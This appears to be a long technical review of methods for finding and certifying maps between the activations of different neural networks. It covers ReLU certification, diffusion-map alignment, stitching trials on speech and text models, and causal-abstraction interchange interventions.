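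The paper uses bisection to find the largest box around a chosen input on which the maximum is zero. This works because if the maximum is zero on a box, it is zero on every smaller box with the same centre. We can try a box, then enlarge it if the maximum is zero and shrink it if not, halving the range of possible sizes each time. Starting from half-widths between 0 and 8, eleven solves narrow the half-width to a range of length 1/256.

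An easier version for a single network checks only whether any other input in the region gives the same output as the centre. For a random network with one input and two hidden layers of ten neurons, no other input within 0.553 of $x = -1$ gave the same output as that point. The interval on which no two inputs gave the same output extended only 0.322 from $x = -1$.

### The Van der Pol experiment

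Cui and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict the Van der Pol oscillator, a system that settles into a repeating cycle. Its two variables follow

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = \mu(1 - x_1^2)x_2 - x_1,$$

with $\mu = 1$. Each network takes the current state and predicts the state 0.2 time units later. The training data were 1,000 short trajectories with starting states spread over the square where both variables lie between $-3$ and 3.

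The original network has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and two outputs. Nine pruned copies have 40%, 50% or 60% of their weights set to zero. For each copy, the table gives the half-width of the largest square around the origin on which one network's output is a function of the other's.

| Weights removed | Original to pruned | Pruned to original |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.08, 3.08, 3.08 | 3.46, 3.11, 3.86 |
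| 50% | 3.08, 3.08, 3.08 | 3.65, 2.65, 3.82 |
| 60% | 3.08, 3.08, 3.08 | 3.63, 3.97, 4.55 |

The figure from original to pruned is 3.082 in every case because the original network is invertible on exactly that square. A network that merges no inputs has a map to any other network, so we could expect the same figure for almost any second network and learn nothing about the pruned copies from this column. The figures from pruned to original likewise mainly reflect where each pruned copy first folds.

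An invertible map needs both directions, so the smaller figure sets its range. For eight of the nine copies, an invertible map exists on the whole training square and extends beyond it by less than 3% of the square's half-width. For the remaining copy, the guarantee stops at 2.65, which covers 78% of the training square, so an invertible map can fail inside the range of the training data. The exact motion of the oscillator never merges two states, so this fold is an error of the network.

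Heavier pruning didn't shrink the region. The three most heavily pruned copies all have larger return figures than the original network's limit, though three copies at each level are too few to establish a trend. The method also stops at the nearest failure in any direction, so a map may exist on a much larger region that isn't a square around the origin.

### What certification can't yet do

The certificate proves that a map exists, but it doesn't construct one or check one already fitted. The map may also be too steep to use. A natural extension would replace $N_1(x) = N_1(x')$ with the condition that the two outputs differ by at most some small $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The constraint would still be linear, and the maximum would then measure how much the map can amplify an error of that size. The result would also be less sensitive to the solver, which satisfies equations only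 to within a small tolerance.

The size of the networks is a more serious limit. In the Van der Pol problem, passing two input points through two networks with 64 hidden neurons each already requires 256 switches. Cui and colleagues measured running times on single-layer networks and stopped any run after 30 minutes. The number of inputs to a network affected the running time more than the number of neurons did. The paper's experiments use networks with at most three inputs, whereas even the small horse images have thousands of pixels.

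Images raise a further problem because a box around an image contains mostly noise. Two networks may differ in which noise patterns they map to the same activations and still correspond perfectly on real images, so the certified box could be too small to be useful. A possible remedy is to put a ReLU network that generates images from a few coordinates in front of both networks, and certify a box in those coordinates instead.

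The method also depends on ReLU's two linear pieces, so it doesn't extend easily to tanh or sigmoid networks. It does extend to residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, because we can use $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ to rewrite the added input as extra ReLU neurons. Cui and colleagues expect it to work for convolutional networks too, since convolution and average pooling are linear and max pooling is piecewise linear.

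Other certification work checks whether a single ReLU layer merges any inputs. If no layer up to the recorded one merges inputs in either network, a map between the two networks' recorded activations must exist. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) gives a practical check for inputs in a ball, provided the biases satisfy an upper bound, along with formulas for recovering the input. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) adds algorithms for other bounded regions. Restricting the region makes the condition much easier to meet. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2)$ merges all inputs below $-2$ but none between $-2$ and 2.

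Even for one layer, probably no fast method always works. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is computationally hard in general, but gives an algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the number of inputs but not with the number of neurons. This fits the running times Cui and colleagues observed and suggests that certification will remain most useful for models of physical systems with a few variables.

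### How fitted maps hold up on new kinds of data

For larger models, the best available evidence comes from fitting a map on one kind of data and testing it on another. Gorbett and Jana did this with affine maps between text-embedding models. They trained a classifier on one model's embeddings, mapped a second model's embeddings into the first model's space, and applied the classifier to them without retraining it. They fitted some maps on texts from the classification task and others on general text from Wikipedia and film reviews. The table gives the classifier's accuracy with each kind of map, and with maps fitted on general text plus 128 texts from the task.

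| Task | Embeddings mapped | Task texts | General text | General text + 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | OpenAI to Gemini | 91.6% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| News topics | Qwen to OpenAI | 91.9% | 79.7% | 89.2% |
| News topics | Qwen to Mistral | 92.4% | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Encyclopedia categories | OpenAI to Gemini | 98.6% | 53.5% | 94.1% |
| Encyclopedia categories | Qwen to OpenAI | 98.7% | 66.7% | 95.8% |
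| Question types | Qwen to OpenAI | 95.6% | 58.4% | 83.6% |
| Question types | Qwen to Mistral | 96.6% | 65.6% | 87.4% |

Gorbett and Jana's results seem to support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the relationship between the models is largely independent of the task. When the map is fitted on general text, accuracy stays far above chance (7% for the encyclopedia categories) but is 6 to 45 percentage points lower than when it is fitted on task texts. Adding 128 task texts recovers between half and nine tenths of the loss. Armstrong and colleagues saw a similar recovery when they added relevant prompts to the map-fitting set.

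The size of the drop also depends on the measure. Jha and colleagues trained their translators on questions and Wikipedia text, then tested them on medical records. They measured the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They also measured how often the correct embedding was the closest to the translated one among 8,192 candidates.

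| Translation | Cosine, familiar text | Closest match, familiar text | Cosine, medical records | Closest match, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite to gte | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 8% |
| gtr to e5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.82 | 1% |
| stella to gtr | 0.82 | 100% | 0.75 | 56% |
| gte to stella | 0.89 | 100% | 0.85 | 100% |

For the first two pairs, cosine similarity barely changes while matching accuracy drops sharply. Medical records probably have embeddings that lie close together, so an error of the same size more often leads to the wrong record. A cosine of 0.85 is also weak evidence of a good translation, because on the familiar text a baseline that matched almost no granite embeddings to the right gte embeddings reached 0.85 too. We should therefore always compare a map's score with the score for mismatched pairs. The last translation still works on the new data because the gte and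 stella embeddings of the same text are already each other's closest match without any translation.

Leaving out a whole category is a more direct test of extrapolation. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, used 45,000 ImageNet photographs to fit orthogonal maps from many image models into one shared space. They scored each new image by how closely the models' activations for it matched after mapping. When they excluded all birds or all animals from the fitting images, the scores for the missing category were largely uncorrelated with those from maps fitted with it. Fitting on birds alone gave nearly the same scores for birds as fitting on the full set of images.

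The same maps appeared to work well on THINGS, a separate collection of object photographs. Saha and colleagues measured how similarly groups of models ranked the images in each collection, and the pattern of agreement for THINGS had a correlation of about 0.99 with the pattern for ImageNet. This is a less demanding test, because the overall pattern could persist even if many individual images were mapped badly. ImageNet also covers many kinds of everyday object, so much of THINGS, though new, may fall within the range of the images used to fit the maps.

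When a map performs poorly after a shift in the data, a better map may still exist. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) replaced 85% of the images in a standard collection of small photographs with black-and-white outlines. A direct orthogonal map between two of the models then performed poorly. Mapping through a space shared with other models worked better, and stitching accuracy rose steadily as more models joined. If the maps into and out of the shared space are also orthogonal, their composition is an orthogonal map between the original two models, so a better map of the same kind existed and the direct fit failed to find it.

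## Full runs: from toy curves to speech and text models

The neighbourhood method has had seven trials besides the parabola. Three are in the preprint and progress from a line to a square to images. The other four are in Stroescu's thesis and use networks that process vibrations, speech and text. The preprint gives no error figure for the map in any of its three trials, and most of the thesis's scores look weaker when compared with simple alternatives.

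### A line with two sets of inputs

When the two networks receive different inputs, we need a rule $R$ that gives each input of network 1 its partner in network 2. Bertalan and colleagues then require

$$T(H_1(x)) = H_2(R(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in D,$$

where $R$ is an isometry. Applying $T^{-1}$ to both sides gives the equation for Kobayashi's T-equivalence, with activations in place of outputs.

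The first experiment uses the uneven stretching from earlier, $S(x) = 2 + 2x + \sin(4\pi x)/(3\pi)$, as its rule. This isn't ordinarily an isometry, but it becomes one if we measure both lines in network 1's units, so that each piece of the second line has the same length as the corresponding piece of the first. Consistent neighbourhoods put both lines in these units, because the Mahalanobis correction treats corresponding clouds as equally large.

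Both networks have three hidden neurons (1-3-1) and learn $f(x) = -(x - 0.25)^2 - 1$. Network 1 learns it from 900 inputs between 0 and 1, and network 2 from 900 inputs between 2 and 4. A map that used only the outputs would fail because the inputs 0 and 0.5 have the same target in network 1, about −1.06, but their partners in network 2, the inputs 2 and 3, have targets of about −4.06 and −8.56.

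Bertalan and colleagues recorded three internal neurons from each network and computed diffusion maps twice, once with ordinary distances and once with Mahalanobis distances. With ordinary distances, each network gave a smooth coordinate along the line, but the two were unevenly spaced in different ways, and changing the sign of one didn't turn it into the other. With Mahalanobis distances, the coordinates almost coincided after a change of sign. This is the only one of the seven trials that tests what the Mahalanobis correction adds, and the evidence is a pair of plots.

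Network 2's training error was nearly 600 times network 1's ($8.6 \times 10^{-3}$ versus $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$), but its targets cover a range about 20 times as wide. If these are mean squared errors, the typical error is just under 1% of the range in both networks.

The preprint is unclear about the neighbourhood size and the input range. The text gives 15 points per neighbourhood and the table of parameters gives 11, but this hardly matters when both networks receive corresponding clouds. The input range matters more. The preprint describes sampling both networks between 0 and 4, but $S$ sends that interval to [2, 10]. A diffusion map locates a point on a segment by its position between the two ends, so if the ends of the two samples don't correspond, the map will pair the wrong inputs, however good the neighbourhoods are. Comparing the eigenvalues would reveal this, because the two segments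 would have different lengths.

### Vector fields on a square

The next experiment raises the intrinsic dimension to two. Each network learns a vector field, which gives the velocity of a moving point at every position. The first field is

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_2 + x_1(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 + x_2(1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2).$$

A point that starts anywhere except the origin spirals onto the circle of radius 1. The second field describes the same motion in the coordinates

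$$\hat{x}_1 = \frac{x_1}{20} + \frac{x_2}{10} + \frac{x_1^2}{400}, \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \frac{x_2}{10} + \frac{x_1^2}{400}.$$

Bertalan and colleagues trained each network on 3,600 points. They then recorded five neurons per network at 100,000 points with both coordinates between −1.5 and 1.5, and used automatic differentiation to measure the local stretching. Computing both diffusion maps took 20 minutes on one processor core. A full matrix of similarities between 100,000 points has 10 billion entries, so this speed probably depends on storing only the similarities between near neighbours.

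The two sets of coordinates look alike up to a rotation, except that the preprint reports "some problems at the edges of the square" in network 2. These may occur because tanh neurons flatten out for large inputs, so inverting the covariance magnifies small errors there. The kernel widths also differ, as in the parabola experiment, with $\varepsilon = 0.00121$ for network 1 and 0.00081 for network 2. Each width comes from a median over the whole square, so problems at the edges alone are unlikely to explain why one is about 50% larger than the other.

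It is also unclear which inputs network 2 received. According to the text, both networks use the same square, but the plot of the second field extends only about 0.1 either side of the origin, which is roughly the range of $\hat{x}_1$ and $\hat{x}_2$. If network 2 took those coordinates as its input, automatic differentiation would recover distances in a squashed and slanted copy of the square, and a rotation shouldn't be enough to match them. The experiment is therefore some evidence that the method extends to surfaces and to large samples, but it doesn't test the finished map, because the preprint shows only the two sets of coordinates and no reconstructed activations.

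### The horse and two cameras

The last experiment in the preprint uses the rotating horse and its two cameras. Bertalan and colleagues divided a full turn into 3,600 steps and used three fifths of it, which gave 1,943 training images and 216 validation images per camera. The images from this partial turn form a curve with two ends, so one coordinate and a sign are enough to align the networks. Images from a full turn would form a loop, which is harder to align.

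For each camera, they trained an autoencoder whose encoder turns a noisy image into a code of six numbers and whose decoder turns the code into a clean image. To get from one camera's image to the other camera's view, they:

1. ran the image through the first encoder to get its six-number code;
2. interpolated from this code to the first network's diffusion-map coordinate;
3. multiplied by 1 or −1 and found the nearest coordinate in the second network's diffusion map;
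4. interpolated from that coordinate to the second network's code;
5. ran the second decoder on this code.

The result is a picture of the horse from the second camera, and the horse in it turns as the horse in the first image turns. The alignment used only two matched pairs of images, to fix the sign, so the matching rotation is good evidence that both corrected coordinates follow the horse's angle.

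The preprint reports no error for the map, only the losses of the two autoencoders, which measure how well each network reconstructs its own camera's images. These losses were 0.12 and 0.11 on training images and 0.26 and 0.11 on validation images. A natural measure of the map's error would be the difference in degrees between the angle of the original image and the angle in the reconstructed view, since the angle of every rendered image is known.

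The neighbourhoods in this experiment are also large. Each contains 431 consecutive images in order of angle, about a fifth of the whole range, and the network's response may bend considerably over that distance. The centres can't lie within 215 images of either end, so the map-fitting set leaves out roughly the first and last tenth of the turn.

A much simpler method might have worked as well. Both cameras see the same evenly spaced angles, so one could sort each network's codes along their curve and match them by position. This requires a way to tell which ends of the curves correspond, but no Mahalanobis distances. Sorting doesn't work on a surface, so we would learn more about the method by testing the full map with two varying angles.

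### Adapting the method to sequences and text

Stroescu wanted to combine existing networks into new ones without further training, so the thesis tests each map by stitching. It uses four pairs of networks:

- **Vibrations.** An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and a transformer both decide whether any blade of a rotary mower is faulty. Each input covers 20 milliseconds and has 100 time steps of six measurements.
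- **Speech.** Wav2Vec2 turns English speech into English text, and Speech2Text2 turns English speech into German text.
- **Sentiment.** XLNet and RoBERTa label English sentences as positive or negative.
- **Speech to sentiment.** The map joins Wav2Vec2 to XLNet, to judge the sentiment of speech.

A sequence has separate activations at every step, so recording all of them gives far too many numbers. For the vibrations, Stroescu cut each sequence into slices of 25, 10, 2 or 1 equally spaced steps and treated every slice as a separate point. Speech recordings vary in length, so only single-step slices would fit them all. Memory limited the sample to 128 recordings, and taking 64 random steps from each gave 8,192 points. The map then handles each step without its neighbours, though the networks have already mixed in some context by the layer where the activations are recorded. Because the points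 come from only 128 recordings, they also cover less variety than points from 8,192 separate recordings would.

Two networks may also divide the same input into different numbers of steps. When fitting the map, Stroescu cut the longer sequence to the length of the shorter one. When running the stitched network, the program cut surplus steps and filled missing ones with averages. XLNet and RoBERTa produce sequences of similar length, but step 10 in one needn't be the same word as step 10 in the other. The mismatch is severe for speech and text because Wav2Vec2 produces a step about every 20 milliseconds. A sentence of 40 tokens would be matched with less than the first second of its recording, so most of the pairs used to fit that map didn't correspond.

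The next problem is that the receiving network needs a value for every neuron in the layer, but the map predicts only some of them. For XLNet, for example, it covers only 24 of 768. Stroescu first set the rest to zero, then found that using the average of the predicted neurons at each step worked better. This gives hundreds of neurons the same value, which a real input is unlikely to do. As a better solution, the preprint suggests estimating every other neuron as a function of the diffusion-map coordinates. Fitting these functions would need only activations that the receiving network has already computed.

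Finally, text has no small neighbourhoods, because we can't change a word by 1%. Stroescu therefore added random noise to each model's token embeddings. The two models embed tokens differently, so the noise in one doesn't correspond to the noise in the other, and the thesis acknowledges that the required diffeomorphism may not exist. One could instead swap single words and give both models the same altered sentences, though these changes may be too large for the linear approximation.

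The noise is questionable even for vibrations and speech. It varies each of the 600 numbers in a vibration sequence independently, whereas real vibrations probably vary in far fewer ways. The clouds therefore extend off the input manifold, and the corrected distances include directions in which real inputs never differ.

### Checking the scores

The table gives the best score for each map and the score for always giving the more common answer. "Accuracy" compares the stitched network's output with the correct labels, and "agreement" compares it with the receiving network's own output. The fourth column shows how many neurons in the replaced layer the map predicted.

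| Map | Score | Always the commoner answer | Neurons predicted | Input to receiving network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to LSTM | 0.883 accuracy | 0.50 | 1 of 1 | Zeros |
| LSTM to transformer | 0.843 accuracy | 0.50 | 16 of 64 | Zeros |
| Speech2Text2 to Wav2Vec2 | 0.897 agreement | – | 128 of 4,096 | Real speech |
| Wav2Vec2 to Speech2Text2 | 0.697 agreement | – | 128 of 1,024 | Real speech |
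| RoBERTa to XLNet | 0.966 agreement | 0.932 | 24 of 768 | Real text |
| XLNet to RoBERTa | 0.892 agreement | 0.608 | 16 of 1,024 | Real text |
| Wav2Vec2 to XLNet | 0.654 agreement | 0.934 | 24 of 768 | Real text |

The vibration results are the most convincing. The receiving network's input was all zeros, so all its information about the mower came through the map, and both scores are far above 0.50. The stitched version was slightly more accurate than the LSTM on its own, which scored 0.879, but the difference is only four of 1,024 test sequences.

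However, accuracy is a poor measure of whether the activations match. The transformer's own accuracy was 0.966, so a map that transferred only the transformer's prediction could have scored 0.966 in the LSTM. In the other direction, a map that transferred only the LSTM's prediction could have scored 0.879, more than the 0.843 the actual map achieved.

The LSTM raises false alarms on 25% of fault-free mowers, and the transformer on only 5%. When the map leads from the transformer to the LSTM, the stitched network raises them on 24%, about as often as the LSTM, even though its information comes from the better network. This suggests that the map reproduces something of the LSTM's activations. Counting how often the stitched network and the LSTM give the same answer would show how much.

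The reverse map also gives a network that reaches only 76%. Perhaps the LSTM's activations merge sequences that the transformer distinguishes, in which case no invertible map exists. The slicing could also be the cause, because the LSTM has only one activation per step. With one-step slices, the map has to predict 16 transformer activations from a single number, and this version did worst, at 0.779. The best scores in the two directions come from different slicings, with two steps for the map into the LSTM and ten for the map into the transformer. With ten steps both ways, the scores are 0.876 and 0.843.

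In the other three trials, the receiving network also got real input. Stroescu states that the results would not have been possible without it. Information from that input probably reached the output through skip connections around the replaced layer. Leaving the original layer in place would have given an agreement of exactly 1. The scores therefore measure how little the map disturbed the receiving network, rather than how much information the map carried.

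In the best speech result, the map supplied only 128 neurons, 3% of the layer, and an average filled in the other 97%, yet the agreement with Wav2Vec2 was 0.897. In the one sentence the thesis prints, the output differed from Wav2Vec2's by a single letter. It is hard to believe that 128 neurons carried a whole sentence so accurately while the rest of the layer held no information. The thesis doesn't specify whether the agreement counts sentences, words or letters.

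The sentiment scores raise a similar doubt. Of the 500 test sentences, XLNet labelled 6.8% positive and RoBERTa labelled 39.2% positive, so the two models disagree on at least 32% of them. If the map had carried only one model's label to the other, the agreement could have been at most 0.68. It was 0.966 in XLNet and 0.892 in RoBERTa. The first model's activations might be enough to predict the second model's different label, but the simpler explanation is that the second model computed its label directly from the sentence.

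The 0.966 is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "negative" would give an agreement of 0.932 with XLNet. The map reduces the number of disagreements from 34 to 17. In an earlier test with 100 sentences and a map fitted on a different random sample, the agreement was 0.86, below the 0.94 for always answering "negative". The result seems to depend heavily on which sentences are used to fit the map.

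Speech to sentiment did worst, with an agreement of 0.654 against 0.934 for always answering "negative". XLNet labelled 6.6% of the 500 sentences positive and the stitched network labelled 40% positive. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

$$0.066 \times 0.40 + 0.934 \times 0.60 \approx 0.587.$$

So the score is somewhat better than chance. XLNet labelled 33 sentences positive and the stitched network labelled 200 positive. If they shared $a$ of these, they disagreed on $(33 - a) + (200 - a)$ sentences. The reported total is 173, so $a = 30$. The stitched network therefore agreed with XLNet on 30 of the 33 positive sentences but also labelled 170 of the 467 negative ones positive. The 40% may be rounded, but even at 36% the overlap would be 20, against about 12 expected by chance.

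The labels are therefore related, but this is little evidence that the map transferred sentiment from the speech activations. XLNet also received the written text, from which it can identify every sentence it labels positive. Inserting the mapped activations may simply have shifted many of its labels towards "positive".

### The missing controls

The most useful control would have been to give the receiving network its real input and fill the replaced layer with its average activations. If the agreement stayed near 0.9, the map would have contributed almost nothing. A second control would have been to insert activations mapped from the wrong sentence or recording. These activations would still be realistic, so any drop in agreement must come from the information they carry about the input.

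The thesis also lacked a simpler map for comparison. Every point in its map-fitting sets had a partner, so Stroescu could have fitted an ordinary linear regression to the same pairs. Without this comparison we can't tell whether neighbourhoods and diffusion maps helped, particularly since the final interpolator was fitted to all the pairs.

Neither the preprint nor the thesis compares pairs of networks that learned the same task with pairs that didn't. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* shows how to do this, though it measures similarity and doesn't build maps. It trained two networks from the same starting weights on the same images of handwritten digits in the same order, one to name the digit and the other to decide whether it was odd or even. After training, the hidden activations differed more between tasks (0.33) than within them (0.20), on a measure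 where 0 means identical up to rotation and scale. Before using a map's error to judge whether two networks have learned the same task, we would want to know whether it shows a similar gap.

### Later work on larger models

No later study seems to have applied the Mahalanobis version of the method to larger models. The closest work uses similar eigenvectors without correcting the distances. Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, connect each activation to its nearest neighbours and compute the leading eigenvectors of the resulting graph. They then look for a matrix $C$ that converts functions written in one network's eigenvectors into the same functions written in the other's. If $A$ and $B$ hold the coefficients of functions known to correspond, such as distances to a few matched points, they minimise

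$$\|CA - B\|^2 + \text{penalties},$$

where one of the penalties favours matching eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues. For two networks related by an isometry, $C$ is orthogonal and plays the role of $O$. Otherwise it can be any matrix, which lets it absorb some of the stretching. Once they have $C$, they use it to guess partners for all the other points, and can then fit an ordinary map to these pairs. They report near-perfect stitching and retrieval from typically 50 known pairs or fewer.

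The approach did much worse on a harder problem. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, applied it to DINOv2, an image model, and MiniLM, a separately trained text model. The test was to match each of 1,000 photographs to its caption, which random guessing gets right 0.1% of the time. The table compares the approach with an orthogonal Procrustes map fitted directly to the models' activations.

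| Known pairs | Eigenvector method | Orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 12.1% |
| 500 | 4.3% | 55.5% |

Sarkar concludes that the two sets of activations aren't related by an isometry, even though the two models' eigenvalues were very similar. Their eigenvectors matched poorly. On average, less than 5% of the squared weight in each row of $C$ fell on the matching eigenvector, compared with 2% for a random matrix of that size. Comparing eigenvalues can therefore rule out a match between two networks but can't confirm one.

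Sarkar used ordinary distances, so this doesn't test the Mahalanobis correction. Adding it would require small clouds of images and matching clouds of captions that vary in the same way, and it isn't obvious how to produce these.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025) come closer to the idea behind the correction in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*. They assume that different models describe approximately the same manifold, and they measure distances along it with a pullback metric, which gives each small step the length it has after a chosen map is applied. Their method scales to large vision models, and they tested it on stitching and retrieval.

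## What a successful map does and does not show

A map between two networks can be smooth, invertible and accurate on new inputs even if the networks have nothing in common except their inputs. A map that passes these tests therefore doesn't show that the networks have learned the same task, which is the question Kevrekidis set out to answer in a 2019 talk.

### The map exists whatever the tasks are

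As we saw when choosing neurons, if the selected activations $H_1$ and $H_2$ both embed the input manifold $\mathcal{M}$, then $T = H_2 \circ H_1^{-1}$ is a smooth map between them, with smooth inverse $H_1 \circ H_2^{-1}$. The proof does not use any facts about what either network learned. The existence of the map therefore shows only that both sets of neurons keep all the information about where an input lies on $\mathcal{M}$.

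In the internal-neuron version of the problem, we record at least $2d+1$ neurons so that the map will exist, but if it is bound to exist, we learn nothing about the tasks by finding it. A map between outputs alone is more informative because it exists less often. Networks usually give the same output for some different inputs, and an invertible map between outputs can exist only if both networks do this for the same inputs.

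The networks don't need training. Take a tanh network with random weights whose first layer computes $\tanh(Wx + b)$. Since $Wx$ is a random linear map, $Wx + b$ is an embedding with probability one if the layer has more than $2d$ neurons, by the theorem of Sauer and colleagues. Applying tanh to each coordinate preserves the embedding, because tanh is strictly increasing and its slope is never zero. We can repeat the argument for each later layer, using the previous layer's activations as the input manifold. An untrained tanh network with at least $2d+1$ neurons in every layer therefore embeds a compact $\mathcal{M}$ at every layer, with probability one. This proof doesn't need the assumption we made for trained networks, that the neurons behave like typical functions.

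In the parabola experiment, a single neuron is enough. The stand-in for network 1 has the hidden activation $u = \tanh(2x + 1.8)$. Give an untrained neuron the arbitrary weights $v = \tanh(0.7x - 0.2)$. The map between them is

$$v = \tanh(0.35\,\mathrm{artanh}(u) - 0.83).$$

At $x = -0.5$, for example, $u = 0.664$ and $v = -0.501$, as the formula predicts. The map is exact and invertible on the whole interval, even though the second neuron has learned nothing.

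Matching every layer instead of just one still doesn't show that two networks work the same way. Let $T_k$ map network 1's activations at layer $k$ to network 2's, and let $f_k$ and $g_k$ be the functions that take network 1 and network 2 from layer $k$ to layer $k+1$. If we apply $f_k$ and then $T_{k+1}$ to network 1's activations at layer $k$ for an input $x$, we get network 2's activations at layer $k+1$ for $x$. We get the same result by applying $T_k$ and then $g_k$. The two networks therefore seem to carry out the same computation step by step, even if one of them has random weights.

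In the method of Bertalan and colleagues, a small misfit after alignment shows only that the method has worked, even though the alignment is restricted to an orthogonal map. The Mahalanobis correction has already removed each network's stretching, and with it any trace of the task. The remaining coordinates depend only on the inputs, so those of an untrained network should line up equally well.

### What survives every change of coordinates

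If we accept any smooth invertible map as a match, we treat all coordinate systems for a layer's activations as equally good. The map then lets us compare only properties of the networks that don't depend on the coordinates.

Near a single input, the rank of a layer's Jacobian is the only property that stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of one layer with respect to the previous one. New coordinates before and after the layer turn $J$ into $BJA^{-1}$, where $A$ and $B$ are invertible matrices. By choosing $A$ and $B$, we can turn $J$ into any matrix of the same size and rank. If a layer of 512 neurons has a Jacobian of rank 20, it passes on only 20 independent directions near that input, whatever coordinates we use.

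Invertible maps also preserve how a function groups the whole set of inputs by shared output. Suppose one function sends three of five possible inputs to one value and two to another, while a second function sends four to one value and one to another. No relabelling of inputs and outputs turns the first function into the second. With continuous inputs, a smooth invertible map can stretch a set of inputs that share an output, but it can't turn a line into a loop, or either of these into two separate loops.

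An invertible map need not preserve distances, angles, straight lines or the roles of individual neurons. It also need not preserve sparsity, where only a few neurons are active at a time, because a change of coordinates can create or destroy it.

Much of what a network learns about its task seems to lie in properties that an invertible map need not preserve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports figures for a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Its input consists of four short lists of numbers, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The answer is "true" if the statements $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ are both true or both false. In samples of 1.28 million inputs, the researchers found no two that gave the same activations. The table shows how close the closest pairs came.

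| Layer | Closest pair, same answer | Closest pair, different answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.085 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.00057 | 0.024 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.00045 | 0.032 | 71 |
| 3 | 0.00033 | 0.089 | 270 |

These results are averages over ten random seeds and vary widely between seeds, but the trend is strong. By the third layer, the network has brought some inputs with the same answer to nearly the same point while keeping inputs with different answers apart. This layer still counts as equivalent to the raw input if the map can stretch distances freely.

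### Interchange interventions

We can find out how a network uses its activations by changing them and watching the output. *Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing in this way whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which works like the swaps in Grant's Model Alignment Search but within one network. We run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. An invertible *alignment map* $\varphi$ converts the activations from each run into coordinates. We then replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and $\varphi^{-1}$ converts the result back into activations for the remaining layers.

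We make the same swap in one of the algorithm's variables. For the equality task, the algorithm might first compute whether $x_1 = x_2$ and whether $x_3 = x_4$, and then compare the two results. Suppose both equalities are true for the base, so the answer is "true", but $x_1 = x_2$ is false for the source. After we swap in the source's value for $x_1 = x_2$, the algorithm answers "false", and the network should do the same. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

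This test also applies to pairs of networks. If two networks both match the same algorithm under intervention, that is good evidence that they work in the same way only if networks that work differently would fail the test.

### Any network can match any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that they need not fail. If $\varphi$ can be any invertible map, every network matches every algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

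- The set of inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- No layer merges any inputs.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the least obvious, since ReLU layers can map different inputs to the same output. The paper proves that it holds for transformers with probability one when the weights are random.

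The proof builds the algorithm's answers into the map. $\varphi$ sends the activations for each input to a point where each coordinate alone identifies the input. With two coordinates, input $a$ might go to (1, 1) and input $b$ to (2, 2). Replacing $a$'s first coordinate with $b$'s gives (2, 1), which no input produces, so we can let $\varphi^{-1}$ send that point to any unused activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. There are always enough unused activations, because there are only countably many swaps but uncountably many activations that lead to each output.

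This map is another lookup table, and it needn't be continuous. To test whether such a map could be fitted in practice, the researchers trained invertible coupling networks as alignment maps and scored them on swaps not used in training. On the equality task, orthogonal maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are harder to reach there. With coupling networks, the difference disappeared and the scores were nearly perfect at every layer. But when the network under study had random weights, the most complex map also scored over 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing would give about 50%.

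The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and a task called indirect object identification. After "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Coupling maps scored 100% on models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task when trained. On the two smaller ones, the maps scored lower after training than before it.

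A model can score 100% without being able to solve the task because the score counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, $\varphi^{-1}$ can make the model output the right answer, even if the model would never do so without the swap.

The maps also worked on sentences that were not in their training data, which suggests that the results are not just overfitting. But coupling maps scored about 50% on one false hypothesis about the equality network, an algorithm that just copies $x_1$ and does all its computation in a single later step. They fitted over 99% of the training swaps when there were only 1,000, but never more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for this algorithm too, so these coupling networks were probably too small to express it.

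A harder test of generalisation did separate a trained model from a random one. In the main experiment, the same names could appear in both training and test sentences. When the test used entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained one, coupling maps still scored 100% and orthogonal maps did fairly well. This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that the maps for random models depended on particular names, while the trained model has a more general way to represent the order of names.

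The complexity of the map needed to match the algorithm was also somewhat informative. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A coupling network with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Coupling networks with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later, and orthogonal maps came close only at the end. Training seems to make the variable easier to read and change with a simple map.

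### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. The best evidence for this comes from a task that two algorithms solve in different ways. The first checks whether

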